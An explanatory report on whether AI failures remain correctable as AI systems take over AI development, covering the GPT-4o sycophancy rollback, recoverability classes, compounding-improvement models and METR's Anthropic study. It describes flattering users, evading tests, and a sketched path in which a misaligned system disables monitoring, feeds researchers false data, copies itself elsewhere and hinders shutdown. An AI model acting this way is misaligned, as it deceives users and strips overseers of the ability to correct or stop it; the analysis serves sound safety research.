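# Whether AI failures can still be corrected when AI systems improve faster than human oversight

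## How AI failures are corrected today, and what self-improvement changes

Companies that build AI systems test each new system before release, then monitor it in use and fix the faults that testing missed. This approach has worked fairly well for chatbots, because users can see many of the mistakes and the company can replace a faulty version within days. But AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. If they come to do nearly all of it, new versions could arrive faster, and people might no longer find and fix the faults in time.

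OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went through one complete correction cycle in April 2025 and published a detailed account of it.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2 May 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse, none of which OpenAI had intended. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), mentions a user who jokingly proposed opening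 a cafe that served soggy cereal and was told by ChatGPT that the plan had potential.

Users were the first to notice that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes a week in which they filled social media with examples. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with one complaint on the Friday and promised a fix. On the Sunday he wrote publicly that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (*Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why*, The Star, 2025). By then OpenAI had reached the same view through its own monitoring. Late that night its engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction time,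 from the first release of the faulty version to the end of the repair, was five days.

OpenAI removed the update before it understood the fault. Its teams gathered at short notice on the same Monday to look for the cause, and on 2 May the company still called its explanation an early assessment. It could fix the problem without first explaining it because it had kept the old version.

### Training, testing and release

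A model such as GPT-4o is a neural network, made of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge.

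Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers first train it to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. No engineer writes the resulting behavior as rules, so developers can't correct a failure by finding and deleting a faulty line.

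Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. A model that pursues other aims is misaligned. Sycophancy is a fairly mild form of misalignment, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that it was concerning to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

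The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company tested the candidate with automated question sets and with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff tried it out, and the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The model did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test liked it and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, opened a discussion channel about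 sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers gave the team's warning less weight than the usage figures and released the model, which the company later called the wrong decision.

Deployment means making a finished system available to the public or only inside the company that built it. Developers keep collecting feedback after deployment and update the system, usually through more post-training because a new pre-training run costs far more. GPT-4o received five major updates in under a year.

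### What the cycle takes for granted

Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, and the steps are those of ordinary software repair. People run the system, notice a failure, find its cause, decide what to do and make the repair, though not always in that order. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, calls the attitude behind this approach the "procrastination principle", which means moving forward and adjusting as problems turn up. He credits it with producing the internet and Wikipedia, but in an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, he said he was much less certain of it for AI.

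One reason for doubt is that people can only correct a failure they notice. Anyone reading extreme flattery would notice it, but they might miss a subtler version. Goldman quotes Adler's warning that training a model against sycophancy may only teach it to avoid sycophancy where somebody would notice.

What happened after the April rollback partly supports him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it to avoid losing gains in math, science and coding. Since March, Altman and other executives had been getting odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and nobody was searching conversations for signs of distress. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having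 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. This count does not show how much the flattery contributed in each case. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Correcting the milder sycophancy therefore took more than four months, while the five days in April were only the time taken to correct its most conspicuous form.

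Those cases are also relevant to a second condition, that the damage stays limited during the repair. A rollback stops further harm but does not undo past harm. Learning from failures in use is tolerable only if there is a limit to the harm a faulty version can do before it is fixed.

To roll back a model, the developer also needs a copy of the old version and the ability to replace the new one. ChatGPT's users accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so the company could replace it for all of them. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can recall it after release.

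People must then be able and willing to decide on a repair. OpenAI decided over a weekend, while its most vocal users were demanding the change. Commercial pressure can also discourage a repair. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

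Finally, the system must not resist correction. GPT-4o played no part in its own replacement, and nobody had to wonder whether it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for such scenarios. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss. In incidents since then, in 2026, AI systems have exceeded limits that their developers had trained them to respect.

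### Systems that build their successors

In April 2025, people directed the building of GPT-4o and repaired it. The idea that machines might take over the building is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. All later machines would have ultraintelligent designers, and he declined to guess what principles those designers would use.

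Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine better than itself. This is because it can design something better than the best machine that people can design, and it is itself a machine that people designed. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to each successor after that.

Chalmers grants that the conclusion holds only without what he calls defeaters, which include disasters, a lack of motivation and active prevention. A decision by people to stop would be a defeater, so the argument does not make an explosion inevitable. The argument also does not specify how much better each generation is than the last. If one generation gains 10% in ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Good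 expected his machine by 2000, but it had not been built by then.

Chalmers also separates growth in intelligence from growth in speed. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but even the early doublings would be a problem for anyone who has to repair faults. A repair that takes five days is quick when a major update comes every couple of months, as with GPT-4o, but far too slow if one comes every day.

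The process is now called recursive self-improvement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They write that AI has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable. So far, they describe people gradually handing over work to AI. Early chatbots produced snippets of code that engineers copied by hand. Agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, could later edit whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the code the company adopts. People still choose which problems matter and which results to trust.

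Favaro and Clark think that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is now very good at this kind of work. AI failures are corrected in much the same way, so a system that drove its own development would also be correcting its own failures.

Each condition that helped OpenAI correct GPT-4o could then weaken. People noticed the model's sycophancy because so many of them were using it. A model building its successor inside a company has no such public, and outsiders know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally. The fault might also spread to later versions. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also says that models might instead be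 aligned and capable enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. An older version could still exist, but it might have the same fault, and OpenAI was already reluctant to give up the gains from a single update.

Human decisions about correcting AI also look less dependable. Claude now produces so much of Anthropic's code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that there might be ways to reverse course, but that people might be collectively unwilling to use them because the advances offered by cheap superintelligence would be hard to refuse. He added that a superintelligent system could, by definition, outwit its overseers, but conceded to skeptics that arguing "by definition" may assume the conclusion.

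Public bodies with limited resources have to judge how seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI before the evidence is conclusive. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), mitigation may lag behind capability if they underestimate the risk.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that a misaligned, strongly superhuman system could resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so people might no longer be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause. It also reports the objection that slow experiments, finite data and limited hardware could prevent explosive growth, which would leave people time to keep correcting failures.

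## What makes a failure recoverable

A failure is recoverable if people can still restore an acceptable state and keep the ability to correct the system. Whether they can depends on which state counts as acceptable, who has to restore it, how long they have and how much they can spend. OpenAI's recovery from GPT-4o's flattery took five days if the late-March version of the model was acceptable, and more than four months if a less flattering one was needed. Neither repair could undo the deaths of three ChatGPT users, however much or little the flattery contributed to them.

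Although nobody can undo a death, OpenAI could still change its model and protect other users, so it kept its ability to correct the system after a permanent harm. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over the direction of civilization. Institutions could hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody could take the decisions back. Delegation is recoverable as long as people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

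*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls this gradual handover passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that older writing on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a capable system either crosses or does not.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organization Apollo Research, grades loss of control by its outcome. Loss of control is "bounded" if people can contain it, even with difficulty and at great cost, and "strict" if it is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. A lower grade, "deviation", covers outcomes that are neither very severe nor persistent. The scheme has no grade for a failure that does little harm but is permanent, such as a leak of a weak model's weights.

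*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that an organization can recover only if it has systems, at every level of its goals, that can absorb a failure, reset and rebuild. A hospital, for example, would need software backups and staff who can treat patients while the software is down.

Recoverability is broader than reversibility, the ability to undo an action's effects, and differs from compensation, which makes up for an effect without undoing it. In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that lets people change it, replace it or switch it off. Lermen lists corrigibility among the properties that researchers find hard to define and score. A corrigible system can still do something that nobody can undo, and people might recover from an incorrigible system's actions if they can cut off its power.

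### Undoing an agent's actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by what someone could restore or make good afterward.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes no external state | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outside observer of the change | Act, then notify |
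| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone |

A failure is R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the recovery can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. A deleted public message fails the last condition because its readers may remember it. For the same reason, deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, however good the backup is.

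Restoring a backup can also do new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the changes kept the later edit. When both edits affected the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged and deferred the decision. OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-4o, since rolling back further would have undone later improvements.

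The classes describe what happens when a tool works as intended, so they leave out malfunctions. They also don't measure severity, since a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft. Most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class. These ratings don't show how often agents cause irreversible damage.

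Earlier actions can also make a harmless-looking action irreversible. For example, an agent that has read a private file might leak the contents through a request to a website. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that accounts for this. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that can send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs, some of which contained attacks, and could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of them. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked before 18. The entire difference came from treating web visits as possible leaks. The replay could not test whether a person would have refused permission.

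### Choosing a state to return to

A complete backup may also preserve the fault. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a document. The agent saves version A, which passes a required check, and later saves version B, which fails it. Then a tool call fails. Starting over would waste the approved work, and restoring the newest save would bring back the rejected version. The agent should resume from A if A's approval still applies and the rules allow another attempt.

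One definition of recoverability is a system's ability to choose a starting point that current evidence supports and a permitted next action, or to hold back when the rules require it. The system must distinguish saved states from usable ones and decide whether and how to continue. It must then follow that decision, keep the evidence for it and limit repeated attempts. Even a sound saved state may offer no safe way forward. For example, if nobody knows whether an interrupted payment went through, retrying could send it twice.

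A good final result can hide a bad recovery decision. An agent might restore a saved state that its rules excluded, repair it and still deliver a good document. Zhang and Liu demonstrated this with four deterministic tests and 20 paired file tests. They supplied the rules and checks in advance, so the tests show whether a program follows its rules but not whether the rules identify a sound state.

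The hardest part of recovering a model is knowing whether the older version is fit to use. OpenAI could restore the late-March version of GPT-4o exactly, but it had no release test for sycophancy that could have shown whether that version was fit. If AI systems come to test their own successors, the evidence about older versions may also come from a system with the same fault. People would then need some evidence that the system had no way to alter.

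### Irreversible decisions and permanent losses

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) looks at whole organizations and calls a decision irreversible if reversing it has a large expected cost, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Examples include shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing self-propagating code. Irreversibility by this definition is a matter of degree, so an organization has to decide how large a cost is too large.

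Small risks also add up. If each action independently has probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in 10,000, the risk is about 1% over a hundred actions and about 63% over 10,000. Copies of the same model share the same faults, so they are unlikely to fail independently. This makes a period without any loss more likely than the formula gives, but it also makes many copies more likely to fail together.

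Shu and Wei propose that AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources, such as computing clusters or weapons. The systems should also be unable to expand their own abilities or permissions beyond a small limit set from outside. A closed loop, in which AI systems generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review, would remove this limit.

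Shu and Wei's theorem is that humans stay in charge under these conditions. But the proof assumes human control over decisions, resources and expansion, so the conclusion adds little. The proof does not show that the limits would hold against a system that tried to evade them. The limits also might not survive inside a company that found them expensive, and Shu and Wei expect organizations to weaken such limits in small, individually reasonable steps. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the model for any sector.

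Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "irreversible" for much larger losses. They consider three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot rebuild, and the lasting loss of human influence. A society might take centuries to recover from a collapse, so failing to recover by some date does not prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable.

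They also separate the probability of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. Let *p* be the probability of a civilization-scale AI catastrophe, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if one happens. The total probability of reaching a permanent endpoint is *p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*, where *g* is the probability of reaching one without such a catastrophe, including through gradual loss of influence.

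Separating *p* from *Q* prevents the mistake of assuming that a lower *Q* means a higher risk. Suppose *p* is 10% and *Q* is 80%, so the risk of a catastrophe without recovery, *p*(1 − *Q*), is 2%. New safeguards then stop mostly the milder disasters, which lowers *p* to 3% and *Q* to 50%. The remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from, but the risk has fallen to 1.5%. These figures are only illustrative. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, and nobody has a calibrated way to measure *Q*.

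### When no correction is available

Lermen defines an alignment failure as unrecoverable when people can no longer respond to a misaligned system by reverting to an earlier model, retraining the current one or pausing. Because this definition depends on whether people can still correct the failure, a failure could meet it before the system had hurt anyone.

In an appendix, Lermen sketches how the options for recovery might disappear. The system first disables the monitoring and feeds researchers false data about its abilities. The researchers could still shut down the whole data center, if there is a shutdown mechanism that the system has not disabled. The system then acquires money, rents servers elsewhere and copies itself to them, so that closing one site no longer stops it. It then breaks into the data centers of other AI companies.

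Even then, people could cut the power. Lermen calls the failure fully unrecoverable only after the system has automated the maintenance and power supply of some data centers and released a virus that makes a coordinated shutdown less likely. AI systems have carried out some of the early steps individually, and in controlled tests they have copied their own weights to new servers. As of June 2026, models could not do the robotics needed for the last stage.

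Whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on who has to correct it. A failure could be unrecoverable for a developer that can no longer revert, retrain or pause its model, but not yet for everyone, because the operators of the power grid could still stop the model. Stopping it that way would be much more disruptive.

### Choosing before the consequences are known

People sometimes have to make permanent choices before they know the consequences. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers irreversible land development and finds that the chance to learn more adds to the value of waiting.

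Suppose a dam is worth 100, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to prove worth 40 or 140. Building now yields 100, while keeping the valley yields 90 on average. A government that waits to learn the valley's value can build the dam if the valley is worth 40 and keep the valley if it is worth 140, which yields 120 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 20 more than building now, minus any losses from the delay. The OECD describes this gain, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

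Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 paper's argument assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. AI developers, however, learn much of what they know about failures by running systems and seeing what breaks. A complete halt might therefore cut off some of the information that would make waiting worthwhile. Developers might learn more from a limited trial that people can end, provided the trial itself cannot cause a permanent loss.

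Delay can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a decision may be irreversible. If AI research could produce a treatment a year earlier, some patients would die during a year's delay. So under the theory, waiting is not always better. Decision-makers should count the value of what they might learn and compare the permanent losses from waiting with those from going ahead.

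In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described a related problem in which people can easily change a technology early on but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the pollution was apparent, so many other things depended on cars that change had become difficult.

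Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its costs should be small and easy to remove. He called such decisions corrigible, using the word for choices about technology rather than for a machine's response to its overseers. Genus and Stirling stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also recommended keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. A system with many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few large ones.

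Croy objects that making technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. It may also be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure. Croy would therefore keep some easily corrected technologies among the options without requiring every technology to be easy to correct. But Croy thinks slower, more correctable development can be justified when experience lets people predict serious dangers. Whether that applies to advanced AI depends on how well anyone can predict a loss of control, which is disputed.

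### Four hard cases

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense of R4, because the developer cannot make others give up their copies. Whether it is recoverable depends on what the model can do. If a weak model gives bad advice, people can warn users and offer a better model, and the outcome is acceptable even though the old copies remain in circulation. If the model can help people carry out serious attacks, the developer cannot fix the problem, and recovery depends on whether others can build defenses in time.

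A pathogen released with an AI system's help could cause irreversible deaths, but society might still contain the outbreak, and the developer might still correct the system so that it does not help again. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction. But harm can also destroy people's ability to correct failures. In Lermen's scenario, a virus causes panic and lockdowns that make it harder for people to coordinate to shut down the AI system.

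A claim that a failure is recoverable has to name the system that can be recovered. A developer may be able to revert, retrain or pause the version of a model on its own servers, but this doesn't change a copy running outside its control. Someone has to find that copy and gain control of the machines it runs on before it spreads. According to Lermen, a model small enough to run on personal computers would be very difficult to eliminate reliably. If the people searching don't know how many copies exist, they can't tell whether they have found them all.

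A company that can no longer work without its AI may be unable to recover from a failure, even if the AI accepts every correction. Shu and Wei describe how such dependence grows: the company cuts staff, its procedures for handling exceptions fall out of use, and other software comes to rely on inputs from the AI. Each step may have been reversible when the company took it. Switching the AI off might take a minute, but hiring and training people to replace it could take months, and a company that can't operate in the meantime may not survive that long. Its chance of recovery then depends on whether it kept paying for staff and fallback procedures before anything went wrong.

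## How closed and how fast the improvement loop is

A company that relies on an AI system can still correct it if people build the next version. When AI does part of the building, the time people have to correct a failure depends on which steps still need a person and how quickly one generation of models leads to the next.

### Who checks the improvements

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and examines who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads the code an AI assistant suggests. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the improvements. By this standard, OpenAI had people on the loop when it updated GPT-4o, since reward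 signals scored the answers and managers decided on the release.

Closed loops are rare in every kind of research that Chen and colleagues looked at. In nearly all the papers, a human is on the loop and the system does "bounded self-refinement", meaning it improves by the standard of a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the evaluator or the method of improvement, so there is no outside standard for what counts as better. Only 139 of the papers are about AI systems that do AI research. Most of the others are about systems that improve while in use, train on data they generated themselves, or improve the evaluators.

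One reason for the scarcity is that systems tend to judge their own work poorly. Chen and colleagues cite an influential earlier finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse when they try. In a more recent study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, revision made the drafts more fluent but did much less to bring them closer to the original meaning. Almost every new system in the survey therefore gets its feedback from an external source, such as running the code or querying a database. Self-training works in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and gets worse where no such check exists. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research question is worth asking, which helps explain why people still choose the questions.

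The survey can't show how closed the loops inside AI companies are, because it covers only published papers and companies publish only some of what they do. Only one person checked the automatic sorting of the papers. Also, 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, so it is too early to know which will last.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, so the loop is not closed. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the measurement depends partly on the systems being measured. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six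 months of data is little to base such a projection on, and the remaining work may be harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

### How improvement compounds

Whether the loop speeds up depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Lermen uses the simplest equation for this feedback:

dC/dt = kC

Here C is the capability of AI systems, t is time and k is a constant. The more capable the systems are, the faster they improve. The solution is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. If k is 0.7 per year, capability doubles about once a year.

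In most fields, however, researchers find the easy ideas first. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that a system with twice the capability does twice as much research per month. The time needed for each doubling then follows in three steps:

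1. To double capability, the total research effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. The systems now work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four go as follows.

| Returns to research, r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
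|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | About 119 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8 | About 40 months |

When r is 1, the result is Lermen's equation. When r is 0.7, progress slows down even though AI systems do all the research. When r is 1.5, the doubling times shrink as in Chalmers's argument about speed, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. In practice, r would probably fall as the good ideas ran out.

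These sums assume that the whole benefit of a better AI system reaches the next one, and reaches it at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. His model has four quantities:

- The gain, a, is how much a more capable AI system would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives the development process. A good idea that fails its evaluation, or never gets computing time, adds nothing to the successor.
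- The delay, τ, is the time an improvement takes to come back as greater research ability in a working successor.
- The hardening, σ, is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult.

Burtsev combines three of these into a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, like the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is below 1, its effect dies away. Take a gain of 3 and a hardening of 2. With a closure of 0.5, R is 0.75 and improvements fade. If the company gets better at testing and using what its AI systems produce, so that closure rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and improvements build on each other, though the AI itself is no more capable than before. (With full closure, a gain of 1 and no delay, R equals the r of the table.)

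A laboratory can have high closure in this sense without a closed loop, if its staff review AI-generated research quickly and well. The loop could therefore become self-amplifying while people are still reviewing the results. A fully autonomous system has low closure if its results keep failing their tests.

The length of each cycle limits how fast improvements can compound. If R is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most about 20% every six months, however many chips the company buys. Cutting the cycle to three months would raise that limit to 44%. Companies that want to go faster therefore have a reason to shorten the cycle, which includes evaluation and human review.

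Amplification can also end by itself. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI, and the hardening at capability x is 2/(1 − x). Suppose the gain that survives the development process, χa, stays at 5. Then R starts at 2.5, falls to 1 at a capability of 0.6 and is only 0.5 at 0.8. Once R is below 1, progress continues, but improvements no longer amplify one another unless somebody finds a new approach. Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, so amplification would end after human-level AI but before superintelligence. He doesn't offer these values as a forecast.

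Tom Cunningham and his co-authors independently derived a closely related threshold using methods from economics, as Burtsev acknowledges. Both thresholds depend on how strong the feedback is, which can't be inferred from fast progress alone. A company could double its pace by spending more while R stayed below 1, and if R had only just passed 1, the acceleration might be too small to notice. A benchmark graph isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to estimate the gain and the hardening over several generations of models.

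Looking at a single company could also be misleading about whether improvement sustains itself. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and, through published papers or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the two together would, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total.

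### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most detailed outside study of such a loop. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

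The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to the METR summary that thezvi quotes, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

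Some of this acceleration cannot be seen from outside, because released models reflect an earlier stage of the loop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models in the data, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

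METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself caused most of it, perhaps 80%, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls this substantially uncertain. By a simple calculation, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, an 80% share means AI supplied about 0.7 of the added 0.9, and the rate would have been about 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

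The improvement loop sped up but still needed people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped them do their own research. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is sensitive to how it did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

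Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. That caution is reasonable. In a March 2026 study listed in its *Notes*, METR found that roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known programming benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software.

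Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that those using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with a previous model. The numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

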